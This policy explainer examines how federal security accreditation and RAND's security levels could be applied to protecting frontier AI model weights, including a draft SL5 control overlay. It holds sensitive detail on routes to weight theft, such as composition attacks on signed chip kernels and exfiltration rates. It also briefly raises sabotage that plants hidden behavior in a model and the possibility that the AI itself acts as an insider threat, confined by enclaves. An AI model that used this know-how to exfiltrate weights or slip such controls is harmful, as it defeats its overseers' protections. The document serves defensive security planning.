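# Extending Federal Security Accreditation to Frontier AI Model Weights

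## What is federal security accreditation, and why apply it to model weights?

Federal security accreditation is the process US officials use to decide whether a computer system or building is secure enough for a stated use. The government already applies it to cloud services, military networks and the rooms where intelligence officers read secret documents. Several proposals would extend it to the weights of frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability of their time, and to the data centers that train and run these models. Weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training, and a large language model has billions or more. They encode nearly everything the model can do, so anyone who copies them can run the model.

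A developer that keeps its weights private can refuse dangerous requests, log what customers ask and close their accounts, but these controls don't work on someone who has stolen the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the policy research organization RAND, says a thief would still need computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, or basic design. RAND put the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments) and said an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. Training a comparable model from scratch costs far more. RAND quoted estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both old models by now. A leak is also permanent, and by RAND's count one had already happened to one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably to two.

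Weights are not the only thing worth stealing from an AI company, but they are one of the easier things to guard. They take up terabytes, which makes a large transfer easier to notice, and most staff can use a model without ever reading the underlying file. Research ideas are another matter. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that companies have those scattered across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Accreditation starts by drawing a line around particular equipment, software and people, the authorization boundary, and a file on known servers fits inside such a line much better than an idea does. (Weights that a developer has published are outside the discussion. There is no point in guarding one copy when anyone can download another.)

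AI developers have their own security teams, and some have published policies that tie security measures to a model's capabilities. But RAND worried that one team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond its own company, while outsiders had no common way of judging a company's measures. Federal accreditation offers a partial, ready-made answer. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a catalog of security requirements, called controls, in Special Publication 800-53. Professional assessors check systems against it, and officials sign the results. In another report, on how sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care get companies to follow security rules, RAND concluded that such a regime needs institutions with the capacity to lead it, requirements, verification and enforcement. The federal schemes already have requirements and verification,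 at least for the systems they were designed for.

### The steps of an accreditation

For computer systems, the government now mostly says "authorization" where it used to say "accreditation". Agencies follow much the same sequence of steps.

Suppose an agency wants to use a commercial AI service to search its personnel files. Its staff first classify the system by sensitivity under a NIST standard, FIPS 199. They grade the harm to the agency as low, moderate or high in each of three cases, which are that the files leak, that someone alters them, or that the system goes down. Under a companion standard, FIPS 200, the whole system receives the highest of the three grades, as FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class* explains.

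Military and intelligence systems follow a different rule, Instruction 1253 of the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSSI 1253), which keeps the three grades separate. If a system would do severe harm if its contents leaked but only slight harm if it stopped for a day, a civilian agency would treat it as high across the board. Under CNSSI 1253, the same system would be high for confidentiality and low for availability, with controls chosen separately for each grade. A system that stores model weights but serves no customers might fit this description.

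The grades determine the baseline, a standard set of controls from the catalog. One control, for instance, limits each user to the access their job requires. Some controls have blanks for someone with authority over the system to fill in, such as the number of failed logins that locks an account. Staff can then apply an overlay, a document that adds to or adjusts the baseline for a particular technology or use. Systems that hold classified information have one, and most ideas for adapting the catalog to AI would take this form because an overlay doesn't change the catalog itself.

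An assessor then examines the system by reading documents, interviewing staff and testing whether the controls do what the operator claims. FedRAMP expects its assessors to report what they examined and how, the evidence for each result, where the system fell short and which risks a customer should know about.

Almost every system still has faults after assessment, so a senior government employee called the authorizing official must decide whether they are tolerable. By signing an authorization to operate (ATO), the official accepts the risk on the agency's behalf. The signature records a judgment that the system is good enough for a particular use, given what the agency gains from it. The same system might not be good enough for another use, or for another official.

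Once the system is authorized, the operator monitors it for as long as it runs. The operator scans for weaknesses, fixes known faults on a schedule, reports incidents and seeks approval for large changes. The official can withdraw the authorization if the operator stops doing this.

### Four federal schemes

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), run by the General Services Administration, covers commercial cloud services. An outside assessor examines a service once, and many agencies can then reuse the assessment. In 2026 the program replaced the term "FedRAMP authorization" with "FedRAMP Certification", which comes in four classes. Class A is an entry class for companies new to federal work, and FedRAMP's table of designations matches Classes B, C and D to the old Low, Moderate and High levels. Class D is for services whose failure could cripple an agency or cost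 lives, but it does not cover classified systems. According to FedRAMP, the classes differ in how much information a provider must share and how much continuing work it commits to, not in how secure the service is. FedRAMP does not accept risk on the government's behalf, so an official at each agency must still sign an authorization to operate (ATO).

Providers can currently reach these classes by two routes. The older route, Rev5, generally requires a federal agency as sponsor and relies heavily on paperwork. The newer route, 20x, lets providers apply directly to FedRAMP and relies on automated measurements of a service's security. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced that the program's new rules apply to everyone from January 1, 2027, and that applications for new Rev5 certifications close on June 11, 2027. Class D is so far open only to services with an agency sponsor, but a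 20x version is due in 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Path*.

AI companies have chosen the faster route. In November 2026 Perplexity became the first company of any kind to earn a Class C certification under the full 20x process (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*). OpenAI's ChatGPT already had a Class C certification from the pilot phase, Google's Gemini for Government had a pilot Class B, and an Anthropic product was among the nearly 100 that had begun the process.

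The Defense Department, which the administration also calls the Department of War, adds its own requirements to FedRAMP's. It assigns cloud services impact levels (IL) based on the sensitivity of the data they hold. The *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), published by DISA, the agency that runs the department's networks, defines these levels. IL2 is for public and other low-sensitivity data, and customers reach IL2 services over the ordinary internet. IL4 is for controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which the law or government policy requires agencies to protect. IL5 is for the more sensitive part of that information and for unclassified national security systems, and IL6 is for data classified up to Secret. (The numbers 1 and 3 are out of use.) To approve a service, DISA's authorizing official first grants it a provisional authorization,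 and then the official responsible for the particular military use signs an ATO. The provisional authorization covers only the named service, and DISA does not grant one to a data center as such. DISA can revoke the authorization, but describes doing so as an extreme measure and undertakes to work with the provider first.

IL6 matters most here because some of the people adapting federal rules to AI have taken it as their starting point. According to the *SL5 Control Catalog*, a draft set of controls for AI developers, IL6 consists of four layers: the FedRAMP High baseline, CNSSI 1253, the Classified Information Overlay and the Defense Department's additions to FedRAMP, known as FedRAMP+. Where two layers conflict, the later one takes precedence. Microsoft, which has met these requirements, explains in *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* that the equipment must be separate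 from the provider's other infrastructure and housed in facilities approved for classified work. It may connect only to SIPRNet, the department's network for Secret information, and citizenship rules restrict which staff can access the data. Only providers under contract to the department or another federal agency may offer an IL6 service.

DISA's guide covers information only up to the Secret level. Intelligence agencies have their own rules, which the Director of National Intelligence issues as Intelligence Community Directives (ICDs). ICD 503, from 2008, governs computer systems. It moved the agencies toward the NIST and CNSS standards that the rest of the government uses, and it leaves the decision to accept risk with an authorizing official in each agency. ICD 705, from 2010, governs the rooms and buildings where people store, process or discuss sensitive compartmented information (SCI),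 which is intelligence that agencies divide into compartments to protect its sources and methods. Each of these spaces must be an accredited facility, called a SCIF, and meet detailed rules for features such as walls, doors and alarms. A computer that handles SCI therefore needs separate approvals for the system and the room it is in.

The Defense Department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check that contractors protect the sensitive unclassified data they receive or produce for a contract on their own networks. Level 1 consists of 15 basic requirements, Level 2 consists of the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171, and Level 3 adds 24 more to protect against advanced attackers. The department had planned to begin widely requiring certificates from outside assessors in November 2026, in Phase 2 of the program. In July, it halted that phase, kept the self-assessments,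 and opened a 60-day review (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*).

| Scheme | What it protects | Who assesses | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | Unclassified federal data in commercial cloud services | Independent assessor | FedRAMP for the certification; each agency's authorizing official for the ATO |
| Impact levels | Defense data in cloud services, up to Secret | Independent assessor, with DISA's review | DISA's authorizing official, then the official responsible for the military use |
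| ICD 503 | Intelligence agencies' computer systems | Assessor acting for the agency | The agency's authorizing official |
| ICD 705 | Rooms and buildings that hold SCI | The agency's security staff | The agency's accrediting official |
| CMMC | Sensitive unclassified data on contractors' networks | The company itself, or outside or government assessors at the higher levels | A senior company official, who affirms compliance |

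CMMC is the odd one out. A contractor meets the requirements or does not, and no authorizing official weighs what risk remains.

### RAND's five security levels

None of these schemes was originally designed for model weights, and none of their grades corresponds to a particular kind of attacker. RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker that a system at each level should be able to stop. The figures below are RAND's, as reproduced by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, and are rough upper limits for a single operation.

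| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates; insiders | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states put first | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

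The budgets exclude whatever the attacker already owns, which for a state is a great deal. The budget grows only tenfold from SL3 to SL4, but the attacker also gains legal cover at home and the ability to intercept communications. RAND estimated that the top states could each mount more than 100 SL4 attacks a year. Insiders don't fit the columns well, because a disgruntled researcher has little money and no team but may already have access to the weights. RAND put insiders at SL3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a criminal syndicate.

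To work out what each level would require, RAND interviewed some thirty specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords and bribing employees to a military takeover of the site. The specialists rated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. RAND then assigned defenses against each method to the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 on that method. Eight of the methods looked infeasible for everyone below the SL4 attacker. A company could reasonably ignore those eight if it worried only about criminals, but not if it worried about foreign intelligence services.

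The benchmarks are cumulative. At SL2 the weights stay on servers and off staff machines. At SL3 authorized staff can reach them only through software that makes copying difficult, and the company runs a program to detect disloyal insiders. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave, along with confidential computing, which protects data even while a processor is working on it. At SL5 the weights sit on a completely isolated network, except for copies in production use. The number of independent layers of defense rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

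This scale includes federal standards. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171 and, as a future step, CMMC Level 3. SL4 includes compliance with FedRAMP High, the forerunner of Class D, and SL5 includes protection equivalent to what the government requires for Top Secret and SCI material. At each level, though, the federal standard is only one of many measures. A Class D certification alone would not put a company at SL4, since the company might have no confidential computing and no cap on outgoing data.

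RAND called the scale's benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and expected to correct them. The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a state that had made the theft a top priority. The definitions reflect this disagreement, saying that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attacker, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to". The vocabulary still caught on, and a 2026 draft standard, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, takes its name from the top level.

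There is no official account of which security level AI developers meet, and the indirect evidence is patchy. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart gave a personal estimate, noting that the matter is "not publicly stated anywhere". In 2024 RAND listed urgent measures that frontier developers had not yet comprehensively implemented, including keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, which would fail the SL2 benchmark, though the practice seemed to be disappearing. In May 2025 Anthropic announced its own security standard, meant to protect against criminal groups and most insiders, roughly the SL3 attackers. The standard did not cover state operations directed specifically at the company. In 2026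 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most frontier developers might already be taking the measures at the lower levels, and that protecting research ideas at SL4 and SL5 might need the government's help.

The better-defended companies probably meet SL2 and parts of SL3, though this is a guess. In 2024, RAND judged that no one could meet SL5. It saw no feasible way to protect a model that interacts with the internet from the most capable attackers, and thought that developing the missing defenses might take about five years.

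## What do current federal accreditations leave uncovered at an AI lab?

Federal accreditation protects information that the government owns or has classified. A company's own weights are normally neither, so an AI lab can hold several federal approvals even if no federal assessor has ever examined the cluster where it trains its models.

### The legal trigger

A cloud service needs FedRAMP authorization because of the information agencies put into it. FedRAMP traces this requirement to Office of Management and Budget memo M-24-15, under which agencies must apply the program, with some exclusions, when they buy cloud services to process or store federal information on an agency's behalf. The program's current rules use the term "federal customer data", which FedRAMP (2026) defines as whatever an agency or its users upload, store or otherwise supply to the service, and limits to data that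 agency customers own. If an official pastes a draft regulation into a chatbot, the draft is federal customer data, but the model weights are not, because they belong to the provider.

The Defense Department's impact levels and CMMC likewise apply only where the department's data are present. A lab could keep its contract paperwork on a small separate network, get that network certified under CMMC, and leave every copy of its weights outside it. The SCIF rules apply only where people handle SCI, so a data hall doesn't have to be a SCIF, however valuable the model on its servers is.

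Under FedRAMP's definitions, a provider must report an incident only if it affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. If an outside hacker got far enough into a certified service to copy the weights, the breach would probably put agency data at risk too, and the provider would have to report it. But if an employee copied the weights from an internal archive without going near any agency's files, the provider might not have to report it. FedRAMP's rules don't stop an agency from requiring a provider to protect additional data, but someone at the agency has to think of adding that requirement to the contract.

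### When can the government classify private information?

In most cases, officials can't classify a company's weights, so the rules for classified systems and rooms don't apply to them. Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information*, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets four conditions for classification. An official with classification authority must make the decision. The government must own, control or have produced the information, or someone must have produced it for the government. The information must fall into one of eight categories, such as weapons systems or intelligence methods. The official must also be able to describe the damage to national security that a leak could cause.

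A frontier model could plausibly meet the conditions on subject and damage. One category covers scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the damage from losing a model that is good at breaking into computers is easy to describe. But a model that a company trained with its own money, for its own customers, doesn't meet the ownership condition, which the order repeats in its definition of "information". Other provisions also weigh against classification. Officials may not classify anything to restrain competition, and they must leave something unclassified if they have significant doubt about the need to classify it.

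The government could, however, buy a model outright or pay a company to train one, and the weights would then be government property or made for the government. It is less clear when the government controls a model, because the order does not define control. An agency that runs a model on its own computers controls that copy. But if the developer still sells access to the same model from its own data centers, control of one copy seems a weak basis for classifying the others.

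A certificate for model weights might itself make it possible to classify the weights, depending on its terms. The order's definition of records includes those that a certificate holder creates or maintains, if the certificate puts them under an agency's control. A company's lawyers would want to know this before the company applied.

Nuclear data are the exception, because the order leaves "Restricted Data" to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act defines it by subject: the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition applies regardless of who owns the information, so a weapon design can be secret from the moment a private person works it out. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The government relied on this idea in 1979, when it sued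 to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It won a preliminary injunction but dropped the case after similar material came out elsewhere, so no appeals court ruled on the doctrine.

A model that had learned real weapon-design data might contain Restricted Data, no matter who trained it. No equivalent rule covers the weights of frontier models in general, and Congress would have to create one.

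### One model, four copies

Even where a scheme applies, it covers only what lies inside the authorization boundary. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires providers to include everything likely to handle federal customer data or likely to affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. FedRAMP wants a narrow boundary so that assessors don't spend time on components that don't affect the service's security. In an earlier draft, it proposed excluding anything that met neither test from the assessment. Providers may describe other systems in a supplement, but they must mark them as separate, and including them doesn't make them certified.

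That makes sense for agency data, which mostly stays within one service, but it works badly for a file that exists in several places at once.

Suppose a company finishes training a model and keeps four copies of the weights. The first is on the training cluster, where the company will continue improving the model. The second is on a research network, where staff run experiments and safety tests. The third is in a commercial cloud and serves paying customers. The fourth is in a government cloud authorized at IL6 and serves the military.

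| Where the copy is | Does the system handle agency data? | Which accreditation covers it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | No | Normally none |
| Research network | No | None |
| Commercial cloud | Only if agencies use the same service | FedRAMP if they do, otherwise none |
| Government cloud at IL6 | Yes, up to Secret | FedRAMP's requirements plus the Defense Department's own |

The risk of sabotage could bring the training cluster into scope. Someone who tampered with the training could plant hidden behavior that later corrupts an agency's work, so the cluster might count as likely to affect the integrity of federal customer data. FedRAMP defines "likely" as a reasonable degree of probability based on context, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement. But an assessor who included the cluster on these grounds would be checking whether anyone can alter the weights, not whether anyone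 can copy them. Preventing copying requires partly different defenses.

A thief has no reason to attack the copy of the weights in the government cloud if another copy is easier to steal, because both work equally well.

Further securing the accredited copy can do little to reduce the overall risk of theft. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of theft within a year is 10% on the research network, 5% on the training cluster, 3% in the commercial cloud and 0.1% in the government cloud. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is 1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.999), or about 17.1%. Making the government cloud perfectly secure would lower this by less than 0.1 percentage points, while halving the risk on the research network would lower it to about 12.5%. In practice the risks aren't independent, since one stolen administrator password might give access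 to several systems. Still, the total can never be lower than the risk at the least protected copy, and an extra copy, even an accredited one, can only add to it.

In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer, which is on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model for national security research. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, reports that an OpenAI representative brought the weights to the laboratory in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security. The guards protected only that copy while it was being delivered. OpenAI was already selling access to o3, so it must have had the same weights, or something very close to them, in ordinary commercial data centers. FedRAMP doesn't cover arrangements like this because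 it excludes software that a provider delivers for installation on an agency's own systems.

The Defense Department has since gone much further. In May 2026 its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named eight companies that would deploy AI on its IL6 and IL7 networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. DISA's guide stops at IL6, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls IL7 a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. Some of the companies were still settling their contracts then, and the department gave no date for the models' arrival. Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that in August, after months of security testing, the department approved a version of ChatGPT for unclassified work.

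Anthropic's Claude previously ran on classified networks as part of the data company Palantir's Maven system. The Defense Department then clashed with Anthropic over limits on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and designated the company a supply chain risk. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models by September 2026, and that officials expected to finish that month. Moving this much work creates new copies of the replacement models, and it may leave old copies that someone has to find and delete.

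Contract terms can at least limit how widely the weights spread. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says that the company's classified deployment is confined to the cloud, involves cleared OpenAI staff, and does not extend to "the edge", meaning devices in the field. This keeps the weights off hardware that an enemy could capture. Nothing public indicates that any government approval covers the clusters where OpenAI or the other developers train their models.

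The accredited copy of a model is the main one to protect in only one case, when an agency fine-tunes the model on classified data. The tuned version then holds government information and exists only inside the accredited boundary, so existing accreditation fits it well, though it does little to protect the commercial model on which that version is based.

### What a wider certificate might name

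A certificate for model weights would have to cover the weights wherever they are stored or used. Its scope would start with the final weights in every form that can do roughly the same work, including compressed versions and versions tuned for particular customers. Otherwise a company could certify the original and leave a nearly equivalent copy uncovered.

Checkpoints, the snapshots a company saves during training so that it doesn't lose weeks of work in a crash, belong on the list too. A long training run can produce many of them. An early checkpoint is of little use to a thief, but one from the last days of training can be nearly as capable as the finished model. One from before safety training may be more dangerous, because the model hasn't yet been trained to refuse requests. Accreditation could reasonably cover checkpoints from the stage at which they become useful to a thief, and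 require the company to delete those it no longer needs.

The case for including encryption keys is even stronger. If a company encrypts its weights, anyone with the key and the encrypted file has the model. A cap on outgoing data would slow the theft of several terabytes of weights, but it won't stop someone from leaking a key, because keys are tiny. Few people need access to keys, so including them would add little burden.

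An accreditation has to cover hardware, though this is expensive, because the processors need the weights in usable form to train or run the model. Developers often rent these machines, in which case the accreditation boundary also includes the cloud company's buildings and administrators, and perhaps its chip suppliers. The developer may have little authority over any of them. A certificate that covered only the developer's own staff and software would leave out the machines that hold the weights most of the time.

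Whether to cover training code is harder to decide. It contains methods worth stealing, and a saboteur could use it to interfere with a model. But researchers change it every day on their own machines, so covering all of it would bring most of the research staff inside the boundary. A compromise would be to cover the code that runs on the certified cluster, with checks that nobody has altered it, and leave out experimental code. This would help more against sabotage than against theft.

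The most contested item is algorithmic insights, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Examples range from a model's architecture to ways of running it more cheaply. There is a good argument for protecting them. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, whereas a stolen weight file contains only one model. Using the method requires chips, data and engineers. A rival state has those, but a criminal gang would probably have to sell the method to someone who does.

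Insights leak through people. The RAND team held a workshop in May 2025, drew on twenty specialists in AI and security, and identified 44 ways for an attacker to obtain insights. The specialists rated spying through human contacts, and weaknesses in a company's staffing and procedures, as highly feasible for attackers at all five levels of capability. Workshop participants said that even an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, which underlies modern language models, could leak in a casual conversation at a party. These ratings are opinions, not counts of actual thefts, but the basic problem is hard to dispute, because an assessor can't test conversations the way they can test a server.

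Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five security levels for insights, parallel to RAND's levels for weights. The top two levels include isolated facilities with shielding against stray electronic signals, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. These measures would change how the whole research staff works. The team expects security to conflict with productivity more for insights than for weights, and it takes no position on which insights a company should protect.

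It seems better to leave insights out of a first certificate. RAND's two scales are separate, so a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. Work on the weights would still be useful if the government later wanted insights protected too, because the higher protection for insights builds on protection for weights, and a thief can learn some of a company's methods from the weights. Officials would need to word the certificate carefully, because someone could still steal the methods for a lab's next model even if its weights were certified.

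### Which models should it cover?

Most AI models don't justify this much trouble, so a certificate needs some test for the ones that do.

Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, is the easiest measure to apply. A company can estimate it before training starts and have protections in place from the first day, and an inspector can check the estimate against the cluster's records. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But a fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated as training grows more efficient. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, then after two years a model trained with 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations would match one that had needed 10²⁶, and would fall well below the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek provided an early example. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues,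 public reports suggest that its V3 and R1 models competed with leading US models on several benchmarks despite using an order of magnitude less training compute.

Testing a model's capabilities comes closer to measuring the danger that justifies guarding it. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities. A certificate could cover every model above a certain score, though a cyber test would miss a model whose main danger lay in biology. Developers also can't run the full tests until a model exists, and by then its weights may have been on the training cluster for weeks. A score can become outdated too, because better tools and further fine-tuning can make the same model more capable.

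The developer could also decide for itself whether its model needs certification. It knows the model before anyone else does and can act on a worrying result the same day. But it also has reasons to decide wrongly, since a company that dislikes the cost of certification can call its model ordinary, and one that wants the prestige can certify an older model and leave its best one uncertified.

A procedure in the White House's classification rules would reduce this problem. A contractor or licensee that creates information it believes should be classified must protect it at once and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. A developer could likewise designate a model, protect it provisionally and wait for an official to confirm the decision. This review would catch incorrect designations but miss models that developers never report.

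Compute works best as an early trigger, with a threshold that officials revise often. Protection would begin when a planned training run crossed the threshold, and later tests would show whether the model needed to stay covered. Developers could add models below the threshold. Officials might prefer to start from the definition of covered AI that Congress wrote into the fiscal 2026 defense law.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, can still run on classified networks. Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC the department had signed up open-source providers as well as proprietary ones. For these models, an assessor needs to establish that nobody has tampered with the copy, which an ordinary system authorization can cover. Before release, an open-weight model is as easy to steal as any other, and a developer that finds something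 alarming in its final tests can still keep the weights private only if nobody has already stolen them.

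## What would the federal control catalog look like if adapted to model weights?

The fullest public attempt to adapt the catalog is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March 2026 with no official standing. Lisa Thiergart, Philip Reiner and four colleagues wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a project of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology. According to the task force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, participants include decision-makers from AI labs, data center operators, chip providers and government representatives. The draft's acknowledgments list the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA), but caution that the people named may not endorse all of it.

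The task force doesn't expect AI labs to work at SL5 today. It wants them to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, and to have that ability by 2028 or 2029. A lab can change its password rules in six months, but it can't get a new chip designed or put up a shielded building in that time. This version therefore covers only measures that a company has to plan years ahead. There are 43 of them, from ten of the catalog's twenty families of controls. (One, an inventory of suppliers, comes from a companion NIST publication on supply chains.)

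The task force chose the overlay format because high-security organizations already use the catalog and could adopt the additions without starting over. An overlay also makes it easy to see what is new. The complete standard will build on IL6, the Defense Department's level for Secret data, and the task force has promised a later revision that maps SL5's requirements to it. The unsigned *SL5 Control Catalog* gives some idea of what the complete standard will look like. It changes some of IL6's selections and adds new controls. It also has four optional overlays for extra assumptions, such as that the AI itself is an insider threat or that the construction firm is untrustworthy, though two of the four are still placeholders.

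A web version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, updated on June 4, 2026, is still version 0.1 with 43 controls, and its architecture and open questions haven't changed since March. Until the IL6 mapping exists, an assessor could check a lab against these controls but couldn't certify it at SL5, because much of what SL5 requires isn't written down yet.

### A network without customers

The task force designed its SL5 network mainly for a lab that is close to automating its own AI research. It expects such a lab to get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The network therefore has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Staff develop, train and use models on it, but customers can't reach it.

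This sidesteps RAND's doubt that anyone could protect an internet-connected model at SL5, but it also limits what the design can do. Once a company sells access to a model, a thief can go after the commercial copy instead. The design makes sense for a model the company keeps to itself, perhaps for the months before a release, and much less sense afterward. The company also decides which models are "covered models", the task force's term for those that pass the threshold for protection.

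The network contains weight enclaves, isolated zones that hold the only machines with direct access to covered weights. Training, fine-tuning, running a covered model and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) all happen there. Researchers work in the rest of the network, which can extend to offices in other cities if every site meets the same building rules.

Suppose a researcher in a San Francisco office wants a covered model to devise a better training method. The request goes over the network to the enclave, and the model's answer comes back out. If the model proposes an experiment, its code runs on a confined machine outside the enclave, with few privileges and no direct access to the covered weights. If the experiment succeeds and the company wants to use the new method on the covered model, staff must test and sign the code before it can enter the enclave.

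The task force hasn't settled whether an enclave needs a separate rack, room or building, and the costs of these options would differ a great deal.

### Three controls, before and after

Most of the overlay consists of short additions to the catalog's existing text. The table paraphrases three examples.

| Control | What the catalog requires | What the SL5 draft adds |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2), dual authorization | Two authorized people must approve certain commands or actions, which the organization lists | The list should emphasize operations on covered models and their encryption keys. For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must come from the most strictly vetted group of staff. Technical means enforce the rule, for instance by dividing a secret between them |
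| CM-7(5), authorized software | The organization lists the programs that may run, blocks all others and reviews the list at intervals it chooses | In an enclave, all code needs testing suited to state attackers, plus a cryptographic signature. Nobody may write and run code interactively there. Elsewhere on the network, code without full human review may run on confined machines |
| SI-7(15), code authentication | The organization uses cryptography to authenticate the software it specifies before installing it | The rule covers all code on an enclave's AI chips, down to the small programs for single mathematical operations, and the chip checks the signature before running it. The company must also prevent approved programs from leaking data in combination |

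Dual authorization matters more to a private company than to an intelligence agency, because a company can't vet its staff as thoroughly. If a foreign service recruits one engineer, that engineer still needs a colleague's approval to move the weights. In its notes on the control, NIST suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder. But the company decides which operations need two people, and if it is in a hurry, it could list only a few. An assessor would therefore have to judge the list as well as its enforcement.

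The rule on authorized software would probably annoy researchers the most. Many of them are used to opening a session on the cluster, changing a line of code and seeing the result within minutes, which they couldn't do in an enclave. Interpretability researchers would be affected most, since their work needs direct access to the weights and a lot of trial and error. The catalog leaves the interval for reviewing the list of approved programs blank, and the task force doesn't set one, so the company would again choose its own.

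Code authentication checks a program's signature, which shows that someone approved the program but not what will happen when it runs after another one. For example, one approved program might copy a block of memory, a second might convert numbers to a different format, and a third might write results to an output file. Each is harmless and necessary, but an attacker who controls the order in which they run could use them to copy the weights into the output. The task force calls this a composition attack and reports that current chips have no mechanism to prevent it.

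The draft describes two promising remedies. In the first, the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, checks that operations run in an approved sequence, as in a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC. In the second, a lab merges many small operations into larger programs, called fused kernels, and verifies that these can't leak data, alone or in combination. The second approach doesn't require the chip maker's help, but it may make the lab's software more complicated. The draft leaves open whether either remedy is feasible for the work an enclave has to do.

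### How slow should the exit be?

The enclave's last defense is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave, in case an intruder gets past the other defenses unnoticed. The limit applies only to outgoing data, so new training data and code can still enter quickly.

The time a thief needs to copy model weights over a network link is the size of the weights in bits divided by the link's speed in bits per second. At 10 gigabits a second, a common speed in data centers, copying one terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits) takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At 1 megabit a second, it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

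The same limit also slows the enclave's legitimate output. The task force hasn't proposed a speed and lists it as an open question, so the figures below are illustrative. The last column assumes that the enclave sends plain text at four bytes per token and that each AI agent produces 50 tokens a second.

| Outgoing limit | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time if the thief first compresses the weights to a quarter of their size | AI agents whose full output fits through |
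|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes | 6 million |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 6 hours | 60,000 |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 23 days | 600 |
| 100 kilobits a second | 2.5 years | 8 months | 60 |

An SL5 attacker can spend years on an operation, so it could wait out a 93-day transfer if nobody noticed. But a thief who used the whole 1-megabit-per-second link would crowd out the lab's own traffic, and someone would soon complain. A thief who used only a tenth of the link to stay hidden would need two and a half years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. The cap therefore works best together with monitoring, and the task force also requires measures such as accounting for outgoing traffic and looking for data hidden inside ordinary messages. The thief would still have to get the weights out of the wider SL5 network, which has no outside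 connection.

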